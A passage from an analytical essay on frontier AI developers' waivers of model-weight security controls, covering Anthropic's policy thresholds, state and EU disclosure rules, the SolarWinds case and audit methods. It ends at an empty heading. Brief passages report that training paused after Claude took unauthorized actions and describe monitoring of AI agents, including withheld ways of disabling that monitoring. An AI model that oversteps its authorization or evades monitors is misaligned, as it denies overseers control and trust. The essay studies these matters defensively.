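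Meta's wording would make it easiest to exempt the research cluster. If the approval software delays three research projects by a few months, a manager could call it commercially impracticable, and nobody would need to sign a waiver. Meta's framework also builds a marginal-risk argument into its definition of danger, which depends on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A model that only matched what others already offered might never reach the threshold.

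xAI aimed its security at motivated attackers who don't work for a state. Its framework therefore began with a narrower list of attackers, whereas Anthropic narrowed its list later and had to publish the change. Starting narrow gives outsiders less to notice.

#### When the marginal-risk argument works

Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing a dangerous model to a thief, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses a model in a year is:

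1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one developer eliminates its own risk completely, the figure falls to 3.9%, so about four fifths of the risk remains. All five developers can truthfully say this, and if they all treat it as a reason not to act, nobody fixes anything. Yet one developer's fix removes 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the full point it would remove if the other four companies didn't exist.

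So a competitor's weak security is a poor reason to leave one's own weights exposed. The argument for doing so is much stronger once a thief already has an equally capable model, or can download one, because a second copy adds little to what the thief can do. OpenAI's clause comes close to making this distinction, since it requires that another developer has developed or released such a system. A clause that refers only to what other developers fail to do would apply much too early.

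### The research threshold and SL4 in November 2026

Anthropic's current policy was first seriously tested in November 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

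*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic amended its share-offering prospectus to state that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The amendment also dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. The system card for its newest model, dated November 9, says that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the research is heading.

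Models may have crossed the threshold earlier. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to the private version of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. July 15 was one week after Anthropic last reworded the threshold. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did so to avoid this result, and four months later it announced that it had met the new version. But when the figure is that close to 2, the wording of the threshold can decide whether it counts as crossed.

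#### What the policy asks for at this threshold

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that stealing model weights wouldn't make anyone, including people backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Developers wouldn't have to defend against anyone bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime.

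Its plan for itself has five parts:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats
- systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

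Anthropic had launched the security research by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company reached a goal for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The page keeps the original wording and target date next to the result, which makes it hard to lower a goal without anyone noticing. The page would be a good model for a register of waivers.

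None of the five parts sets a level of security for model weights. Anthropic could complete all five, and so keep to its plan, while a foreign intelligence agency could still steal its best model. Anthropic probably isn't at SL4 now, since its ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders and RAND expects protection against disgruntled employees even at SL3, one level lower.

#### Who approved the gap

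The public record contains no decision to accept the gap and continue below SL4. In the filing, Anthropic says that it is "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports will follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The amended prospectus, as Zinner quotes it, doesn't identify who made the determination.

A developer needs a waiver when it fails a requirement. Anthropic turned this requirement into a recommendation in February, so under the policy there may have been nothing to approve. The closest thing to an approval is the adoption of version 3, nine months before the threshold was met. At that point, nobody could have described the actual gap, the models it exposed or the attackers it helped.

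The gap should become more visible in the next Risk Report, which is due by the end of February 2027. Each report has to discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and whether it believes it is meeting the corresponding standards.

Who has to approve that report depends on the argument in it, even if the security gap is the same. If Anthropic argues that its security is below SL4 but that stopping would only help less careful competitors, the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, and the board and the Trust both have to approve. If it argues that the risk is low anyway, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report on their own. Anthropic could make the second argument, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

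The Trust's approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A similar uncertainty affects the commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to highly capable models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic based its determination that it had met the threshold on its expected rate of progress, not on any one model. It could argue either that it doesn't yet have a highly capable model or that it will "imminently" develop one. The second reading is at least as natural, since the determination rests on future models, but the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation.

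#### The delay announced on November 30

Anthropic responded to its security problems by stopping some work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay on November 30, but news reports differ on what was delayed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company may well have done both.

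Anthropic's slowdown counts in favour of a flexible policy, because no clause clearly forced the company to wait. It slowed down at some cost, five weeks after Mowshowitz had concluded in October, from its prospectus, that it wouldn't do so on its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during the company's security drive earlier in the year, product teams had also stopped developing new features and pre-training researchers had worked on safeguards.

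The delay still doesn't do what a waiver would. It holds back the next model, while the weights of existing models remain protected by whatever security they had in October. Its end also depends on a judgment, since Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The date in that condition is useful, but the condition doesn't specify which attackers the company should be able to stop by then.

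A short waiver for the same gap might read, "Until June 30, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal our best model. We are continuing because the following work depends on it." The compensating controls and the signatures of the CEO, directors and trustees would follow. Under the proposed ladder, this would be a severe case at best. A developer has little excuse for not writing such a statement, though it may have good reasons not to publish it.

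### When to change the rule and when to waive it

The best argument for flexible clauses is that people who write detailed rules about future AI systems are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, required a margin that its tests couldn't measure and an interval that made its tests worse. A company that has to follow such rules to the letter assigns its best engineers to compliance and may neglect a danger that nobody foresaw. Rigid commitments could also make companies cautious about promising anything, since lawyers would advise them to publish very few safeguards if each one were permanent.

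Developers also argue that stopping can harm safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. On this view, a rule that made one company stop until it reached SL4 could leave companies with worse security to develop the most advanced models.

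That argument is about whole companies and years of work, and it is much weaker for a single cluster. Requiring two people to approve access to weights doesn't let a competitor take the lead, and a developer that can't meet a rule for three months can say so and keep operating under a waiver. The case for flexibility mostly shows that developers need some lawful way to operate with a gap, and a waiver provides one without changing the rule.

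The main objection to escape clauses is that companies will use them when the pressure to continue is greatest, which is also when the rule matters most. The people who interpret the clause usually want the work to go on, and this can sway them even if they are honest. The shuttle managers believed their analysis each time they accepted a little more damage to the O-rings, and a policy team can sincerely conclude in the last week before a deadline that a requirement was never necessary. If model weights are stolen as a result, tightening the policy again won't undo the theft.

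Bad changes should be harder to make than good ones, and it helps to tell them apart by asking whether the developer would make the change if the control already worked everywhere. The answer is almost certainly yes for the sixfold margin, because no amount of effort would have made the predictions reliable, and probably yes for the three-month interval. It is hard to say for the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which came eight days before activation, a bad time to settle the question.

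A developer could therefore adopt a rule that if any system fails a requirement, the company must issue a waiver for that system and then wait at least 60 days before changing the requirement. During that time, the gap has an owner, compensating controls and an end date, and the people proposing the amendment have to defend it on its merits while the failure is on record. Under this rule, Anthropic could have activated its ASL-3 protections on the same day in May 2025, with a signed waiver for sophisticated insiders, and changed the footnote in July if the arguments still seemed good. No developer is known to follow such a rule.

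A waiver would cause the company some embarrassment, since it would have to admit, at least internally, that it was launching a standard it didn't fully meet. The policy also needs an exception for requirements that are themselves dangerous. If the approval software gave intruders a way into the main data centres, the developer should switch it off immediately and settle questions about the policy's wording later.

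## Deciding what must be disclosed about an unmet control

When the CEO and the safety officer sign the research cluster's waiver in January 2027, they don't have to send it to anyone outside the company. California and New York regulate frontier AI developers, but neither state requires them to file or publish their waivers, nor does the EU's Code of Practice. But the developer has published claims about its security, and the waiver may make some of them untrue.

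### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, which has to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the sensible reading covers any weights the company hasn't made public, including those of a model that customers use through a paid service.

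SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could describe weak protections accurately, follow them, and comply with this part of the law. A developer that promises strong protections and then waives one can get into trouble in two ways:

- It may fail to comply with its own framework.
- It may make a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

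California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for either. The rule on statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, 19 days before the cluster's waiver begins. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, would have counted some critical failures of technical or administrative controls as reportable incidents. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, so the two laws impose largely the same duties on weight security, frameworks and truthful statements.

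The laws require surprisingly little even after a theft.

| | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Definition modelled on California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights | 5 days for a first report |

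Under SB 53, if a criminal group steals a developer's best model, the developer may not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. Regulators are therefore unlikely to hear about an unmet control that only makes theft easier. Anthropic (2026) drafted a stricter rule for national legislation, which would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

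SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Running models on the research cluster counts as internal use. But a company could summarise an assessment of what its models might do on their own without mentioning that one researcher can open the weight files without a second person.

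### When a private waiver makes a public claim false

The answer depends mostly on how the developer worded its claim. Suppose the framework contains one of these sentences while the cluster runs under its waiver:

| Published sentence | Accurate during the waiver? |
| --- | --- |
| "Nobody can access our model weights without a second person's approval" | No. Twelve researchers can |
| "We require a second person to approve access to model weights" | Arguable. The rule exists, but a reader would assume that it applies everywhere |
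| "We require a second person to approve access, except where senior executives have approved a temporary exception" | Yes |
| "We use layered controls to protect model weights" | Yes, but it tells the reader very little |

The third sentence is the best of these. It also helps with the duty to comply with the framework, because a developer that has published its waiver process and follows it can argue that the waiver is part of compliance. That argument is weak if the framework lets any manager waive any control for any period, because the developer could then never breach the framework.

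The fourth sentence shows a drawback of rules about truthful statements. A lawyer worried about waivers may advise the company to publish vaguer claims rather than grant fewer waivers. SB 53 partly prevents this by listing topics the framework must cover, but a company can cover a topic without committing to much.

A statement must also be *materially* misleading. The error probably wouldn't matter to any reader if the approval software failed for an hour on a machine that held a weak model, but it probably would if the gap lasted three months and involved a dangerous model. The good-faith exception would be hard to use here because the CEO signed a statement that a dishonest researcher could probably steal the model. An employee who didn't know about the waiver might sincerely write in February that two-person approval applies everywhere, but the company as a whole had the facts.

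The drafter should therefore check every public description of the control before anyone signs. There may be several; Anthropic, for example, published at least four reports with a section on weight security between February and August 2026. The waiver form could add a "Public statements affected" field, and whoever maintains those statements would have to correct or qualify them by the day the waiver starts.

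Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", so a departure from the policy may not breach the duty to follow the statutory framework. The rule against misleading statements is wider because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it appears.

### Risk acceptance and security measures in the EU Code

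Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a developer sets criteria in advance for accepting a systemic risk, and these normally include tiers based on what its models can do. It applies them with a safety margin that must allow for errors in its assessment and for safeguards that somebody might bypass or switch off. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

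A waiver reduces the safety margin. If the developer accepted the risk of theft partly because two people had to approve access, it needs to check that the risk is still acceptable once that requirement is waived.

The Code also requires a *security goal*, which names the attackers that the developer's security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' capabilities. The developer chooses how strong an insider it plans for, so a company that plans only for employees without access to model weights could claim to have covered insiders. The EU's AI Office, which oversees compliance, might not accept that claim.

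An appendix lists security measures, such as keeping an inventory of every device that stores weights. A developer may depart from a listed measure if it uses an alternative that achieves the same objective. This resembles the payment card rule on compensating controls, but has fewer conditions. For the cluster, the limit on outgoing data could replace some other protection against theft over the network, but not one against theft by disk. The developer may also phase in its measures as a model becomes more capable, and the entire security commitment stops applying to models weaker than one that anybody can already download.

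The AI Office learns more than the public does. Developers send it a report on each model that explains why they consider the risks acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and which security measures they use. They have to update the report if something seriously undermines the reasoning. A waiver that left a dangerous model open to theft by a criminal group would probably require an update, but it is less clear whether the cluster's waiver would. Developers need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their security.

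### The SolarWinds risk acceptance form

In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that the company had misled investors about its security before and after an attack by Russian intelligence. The attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, the company's network-management product, and as many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates.

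The SEC's evidence against SolarWinds included a risk acceptance form from September 2020, a request to accept the risk from older security problems in Orion. According to the form, the number of new problems had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". The SEC treated this as a sign that people inside the company knew its security was much worse than it told the public. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing strong passwords and careful limits on access.

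Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls, and he found the company's warnings to investors about cyberattacks adequate. He allowed the fraud claim about the Security Statement to continue because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company's access and password practices contradicted the statement. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. No court decided whether the statement was fraudulent or how much the form proved.

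The surviving claim matters most to a developer with a waiver. SolarWinds faced trial because it had allegedly told the public something that its own records contradicted, not because it had security gaps or had accepted them in writing. If the company had qualified its Security Statement, the same form would have been much less damaging.

AI developers that sell shares to the public take on this risk too. Anthropic's share-offering documents warn that its models could develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). A general warning helped SolarWinds but may not always be enough. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that investors could sue over a warning that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had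 already materialised. Investors might make a similar argument against a developer that warns it "could" fail to apply a safeguard when a signed waiver shows it already has.

### Do these cases discourage people from writing gaps down?

Fraud cases that quote internal records probably discourage candor, at least a little. Security chiefs and former officials who supported SolarWinds in court warned that staff would stop recording problems candidly if regulators could use their words this way. Anyone who had to sign the cluster's waiver might wonder how "a dishonest researcher could probably steal this model" would sound to a jury. A signed form with the CEO's name on it is also easier to find than an unrecorded gap, which may never come to light.

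The usual reply is that having no record looks worse. After a theft, investigators will read emails and chat messages and question engineers, and they will probably learn that people knew about the gap. Without a waiver, they will find no sign that anyone estimated the risk or tried to reduce it. The cluster's record shows that the developer closed 28 accounts, limited outgoing data, paid for tests and set an end date. That is fairly good evidence of care, and it would also help a developer show that it acted reasonably under SB 53.

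Individuals have also been prosecuted for hiding security problems. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. Covering up a data theft is much more serious than failing to record a missing control, but the case shows that hiding a problem can be riskier for the person responsible than disclosing it.

Some companies have lawyers commission their security reports to keep them confidential, which doesn't work reliably. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it, partly because the bank would have needed such a report anyway. A waiver is an even more ordinary business record, so it would probably be harder to protect this way.

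A waiver is evidence of care only if it is a good one. A form that lists more problems than the engineers can handle, for somebody to accept, proves that the company knew about them without showing much effort to fix them. Developers can make people less afraid to sign by keeping the entries factual and recording what the company did about each gap next to its description. They shouldn't soften the description, because a signatory who reads that "certain access enhancements remain in progress" doesn't know what the risk is, and a jury might conclude that the company meant to obscure it.

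### What Anthropic promises to report

Anthropic goes further than the US laws require by promising to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its Risk Reports. It doesn't promise to keep every safeguard, so it could leave the two-person rule off a cluster and still comply with the policy, as long as it eventually reported the gap.

The policy doesn't define "noteworthy". A developer could reasonably leave out an hour's outage, but it could also decide that 12 researchers on one cluster don't matter much, and no outsider would know. A fixed rule would be better because it wouldn't depend on how worried anyone felt. For example, the developer could be required to report any waiver that lasts more than 30 days or needs the CEO's signature. Either test would catch the cluster's waiver.

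The timing of reports can also delay disclosure of a waiver until after it has ended. If a Risk Report in February 2027 covered the period up to January 19, it would miss the cluster's waiver by a day, and the next report might not come out until August, four months after the waiver had ended.

Anthropic can also redact what it reports for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, and it aims to justify each redaction briefly. Similarly, under SB 53 a developer may redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

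### The weight-security appendices of 2026

The appendix in the February Risk Report runs to about two pages. Anthropic writes that its program protects weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It then describes ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- approval by a second employee for access to weights
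- a list of approved software, so that nothing else runs on employees' devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights
- blocks on saving weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter
- a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central logs that software searches for anomalies
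- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid login details.

This is a useful list. The last control, for instance, would make stolen login details much less valuable to an outside group. But the appendix doesn't state how much of the company each control covers. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic is far more exact about monitoring its own AI agents. It reports that an AI supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, and admits that human review of the agents' commands "appears to be weak". The public text gives no comparable figure or admission for any of the ten weight controls.

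Besides sophisticated insiders, the appendix excludes state attackers with previously unknown methods of attack. Anthropic writes that stopping these groups "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." This is a plain statement of residual risk that could go into a waiver almost unchanged. A nearby appendix also excludes around ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The two appendices define sophisticated insiders slightly differently, because one leaves out people who can only request temporary access. Anyone writing a waiver would need to know which definition applied.

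Anthropic redacted part of the footnote on two-person approval. It also redacted the entire appendix just before the one on weight security, including its title, so the public can't tell whether the redacted appendix concerns weights.

The August edition kept the ten controls and the main exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping the excluded attackers. It also said that weight security is getting harder because new computing power comes from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defences. thezvi called the exclusion of state attackers "No good" because the company now had an unreleased model that it would be extremely bad to lose.

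The redacted caveats on six of the controls are harder to interpret. Without other information, a reader has to put the chance that any one control has a caveat at 60%. The chance should be higher for two-person approval, because the February footnote already had redacted text. The number of gaps did not necessarily rise between February and August, since Anthropic may have become more candid, and its duty to disclose every redaction began only in July.

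Unlike silence, a redacted caveat warns readers that the claim has a limit, and it does so without showing attackers where the limit is. It may also stop an otherwise absolute claim from being misleading. Naming the six controls would have improved the warning with little downside, because readers now have to doubt all ten, including four that may work perfectly.

### What other developers publish

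Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies mostly describe the security a company intends to have, so it is hard to find anything like a list of controls in use with caveats marked.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the most specific about intended security levels. It recommends security in line with particular RAND levels for particular capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but doesn't report whether the company has achieved them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes the kinds of controls it expects for highly capable models, such as layered defences, access management and independent audits, but doesn't identify systems that lack them. xAI's claim that its security stops motivated non-state attackers is so broad that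 a single serious waiver could make it false.

Anthropic therefore looks worse than some competitors partly because it has admitted more. thezvi writes of the failures in the August report that mistakes "don't go away when you fail to talk about them". The report improved his opinion of the company, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst failures. He also noticed signs that Anthropic had completely redacted at least one matter. If readers punish every admission, developers will learn to admit less, but readers can't give a company much credit for candour when they don't know what it has held back.

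### Weighing publication against help for attackers

Security engineers generally want a system to stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. That principle supports publishing a list of controls, but it is a poor argument for publishing an open gap, because the gap is where the system isn't secure. If a developer announced that its research cluster would have no two-person approval until April 20, a criminal group would know which accounts to target and how long it had.

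Attackers also differ in what they would learn from a disclosure. Secrecy offers no protection against the 12 researchers, who already know about the gap, but an outside group may know nothing about it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left simple ways of disabling its monitoring out of the August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, partly because it worried that its own models would read them.

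Much of what the public needs is of little use to a thief. The following division is a proposal.

| Information | Use to the public | Help to attackers | When to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of open waivers on weight controls, and the age of the oldest | Shows whether the company fixes its gaps | Very little | In every regular report |
| Who signed, and the class of attacker that the worst gap helps | Shows how serious the gaps are | Some | In every regular report, without naming systems |
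| The control and the type of system | Lets experts judge the decision | A lot while the gap is open | 90 days after a tested repair |
| Exact machines and ways around the control | Little | A lot, even later | Never, but outside reviewers may see it |

In March 2027, the developer might publish, "We have four open waivers on weight-security controls, the oldest of which is seven months old. The most serious leaves a dangerous model open to theft by a trusted insider, and the CEO and safety officer approved it." A foreign intelligence agency would learn that recruiting an employee might work. It could have learned much the same from Anthropic, which has published that sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of its security standard.

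The second row is the most debatable. If the worst gap helped an outside criminal group, even a sentence without names could encourage the group to start looking for it. The developer should then delay that detail until it has closed the gap, and publish only the count in the meantime. A small developer with a single cluster may have to delay more, because readers could easily guess which system it meant.

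Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) but showed the full text to METR and an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise drew on five passages that the public couldn't read. A developer could show its open waivers to reviewers in the same way and let them confirm the published count.

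The 90-day delay in the third row would give the developer time to look for the same gap elsewhere. If the approval software broke the debugging tools on one cluster, it may do the same on others. A description of the first repair could then lead an attacker to a machine that nobody has checked yet.

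## Checking a developer's waivers from outside

Suppose in March 2027 the developer with the research cluster claims, "Our weights are protected against organised criminals," and its board hires an auditor to check. The cluster's waiver is open until April 20. The auditor can't tell from a signed risk acceptance whether the claim is true, so they have to look at the systems.

In the developer's claim, "our weights" could mean every model or only the newest, and "organised criminals" may or may not include a gang that bribes a researcher. Before testing the claim, the auditor should get the developer to agree in writing to a version that a test could disprove, such as "On March 1, 2027, no criminal group, even with a researcher's help, could have taken a usable copy of any dangerous model." If the developer will only defend a claim about outsiders, the auditor can test that instead but must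 state the limit clearly in the opinion.

The steps below apply ordinary audit methods to weight security. They are a proposal and don't come from a published standard.

### Getting the whole register

The auditor should ask for every waiver that was open at any time in the past year, as well as every refused request. If staff provided only a "representative selection", they would be choosing which of their own decisions the auditor sees. Expired waivers matter because a thief could have used the gap while it was open. A refused request shows that somebody knew about a gap, and the auditor can check whether the work it covered actually stopped.

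Entry numbers help show whether the copy is complete. If they run from 1 to 43 and the auditor receives 40 entries, somebody has to explain why three are missing.

Even a complete register of waivers leaves out gaps that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor lists every system that holds a copy of the weights, collects its access settings, and compares them with the rules. Any missing control should have a waiver. The settings also show whether staff have followed the existing waivers. For example, the cluster's waiver allows 12 accounts and is cancelled if a 13th is added, so if the auditor finds 14, the security team should already have removed the weights.

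Reports from red teams (testers who attack a company's systems with its permission) are another check, and they allow a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose the register lists 40 gaps and a red team has found 10, of which seven are in the register. If the register contains 70% of what the red team found, it may contain about 70% of all the gaps:

40 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 57

That would leave about 17 gaps unrecorded, including the three that the red team found. Biologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the red team and the staff find gaps independently, which is doubtful because both will notice the obvious ones. The true number of unrecorded gaps is therefore probably higher, although any estimate from 10 findings is very uncertain.

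### Testing the waivers

An auditor who can't test every waiver should test all those that expose a dangerous model and sample the rest, because a small sample can miss broken controls. Suppose six of a developer's 40 waivers rely on a compensating control that doesn't work. A random sample of 10 would miss all six about 15% of the time, and a sample of 20 would miss them about 1% of the time. But if only one waiver relies on a broken control, a sample of 10 would miss it 75% of the time.

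The auditor's testers repeat the developer's tests, because the old test report only shows what worked in January. They try again to get a dummy file out of the cluster. If it leaves over the network, the claim about criminals is false.

The auditor then lists the controls that each waiver relies on and checks whether another waiver has removed any of them. The cluster's waiver relies on a daily check of who opened the weight files. Suppose the logging team has its own waiver because its server loses a fifth of all entries. Both sets of signatories may have decided reasonably without knowing about the other waiver, and the auditor may be the first person to read both.

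An auditor can best assess the combined effect of a model's open waivers by drawing each route from the outside world to the weights, marking every control along it, and crossing out those that are missing or broken. If a criminal group could get past the remaining controls on any route, the claim fails, even if the risk in each waiver looked small.

### Questioning the people who signed

The auditor should interview each signatory alone, without the waiver record in front of them, and ask who could steal the model, how, and how long that will remain possible. The CEO who signed the cluster's waiver ought to know that a researcher could carry the model out on a disk. The auditor can also ask whether the CEO knew that a tester had done this, and what test result would have led the CEO to refuse the waiver.

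A busy executive will forget some details after two months, which doesn't matter much, but a mistaken belief does matter. If the CEO thinks the locked cage is already in place, they accepted a smaller risk than the real one, and the auditor should report the acceptance as uninformed even if every field in the record is complete.

It's also worth talking to a few of the 12 researchers, who will know whether colleagues share logins or have found a way around the data limit.

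### Why an accepted gap is still an unmet control

The CEO's signature didn't change anything on the cluster's 64 machines, so one person can still open the weight files alone. The signature establishes who is responsible for the risk, but the auditor has to report whether the control works. Federal assessors likewise keep a deficiency in their report after an official accepts the risk.

Developers may object, with some reason, that this punishes companies that record their gaps honestly. The auditor can address this by reporting separately, for each gap, whether the control works and whether the developer handled the gap properly. The cluster would fail on the first and might do well on the second, while an unrecorded gap would fail on both.

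A claim about attackers can still be true when a control is unmet. The cluster's data limit should stop a gang that works only over the network, so the weights may be protected against outsiders even though the two-person rule isn't working. But a gang that bribes one of the researchers could still get a disk.

Financial auditors use four kinds of opinion, which can be adapted for this purpose. The wording here is a suggestion.

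| Opinion | When it fits | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, with the gap stated | Other controls stop the attackers named in the claim | "The developer's controls would probably have stopped criminals outside the company. Two-person approval, a required control, was not working on one research cluster. Management has accepted this gap until April 20." |
| Qualified | The gap exposes a minor part of what the claim covers | "The weights were protected against organised criminals, except those of one older model, which a gang could probably have stolen with a researcher's help. Management has accepted this risk until April 20." |
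| Adverse | The gap exposes the models that matter most | "The weights were not protected against organised criminals. Management accepted this risk, which does not change our opinion." |
| No opinion | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | "We cannot give an opinion, because the developer did not let us test its limit on outgoing data." |

Auditors should rarely issue qualified opinions, which approve a developer's security with stated exceptions. In a company's accounts, an error at one subsidiary may leave most of the other figures correct. But a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so "except on one cluster" can describe a complete failure if that cluster holds the developer's best model.

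The worst wording would be "Management has accepted the residual risk, and the control is therefore satisfied", because a customer would conclude that the two-person rule works everywhere. Leaving all waived controls out of the audit and then reporting no exceptions would mislead them in the same way. The public version can omit the cluster's name until engineers close the gap, but it must say that a gap exists.

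### Which reviews would reach the cluster's waiver

Four kinds of outside review might cover a waiver like this one. Two come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one from an Illinois law, and one from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

| Review | When | Would it reach an individual waiver? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's procedural review | About once a year | Only to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures |
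| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Under certain conditions, or if the Trust asks | Only if the Risk Report mentions the waiver |
| Illinois audit | Every year from 2028 | Yes, if it is a material departure from the published framework |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Probably depends on the auditor's contract |

#### Anthropic's two reviews

In the procedural review, an outside party checks whether Anthropic kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and never mentions security waivers. Anthropic promises to track and report noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, so the reviewer could reasonably ask to see how it tracks them. But the reviewer could stop after confirming that Anthropic had tracked and reported a departure, without checking whether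 a criminal could steal the model weights, because that is a substantive outcome. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the review's results.

The external review assesses substance, but it starts from a Risk Report. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, lists any disagreements, and recommends ways to reduce the risks. If Anthropic decided that the cluster's waiver wasn't noteworthy and left it out of the report, the reviewer might never learn of it. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions but doesn't promise access to its risk register or its systems.

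Anthropic has to arrange this review only if two conditions are met. The report must cover a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition is met. The first may not be met yet because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic's November announcement about the threshold was based on future models. The next Risk Report might need no external review.

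The Trust can still request a review. According to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the August report and should at least do so next time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions and wrote that the company would in the meantime be "grading its own homework". The Trust gained its power to request a review after they wrote this, and using it would answer part of their criticism.

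#### Audits in Illinois

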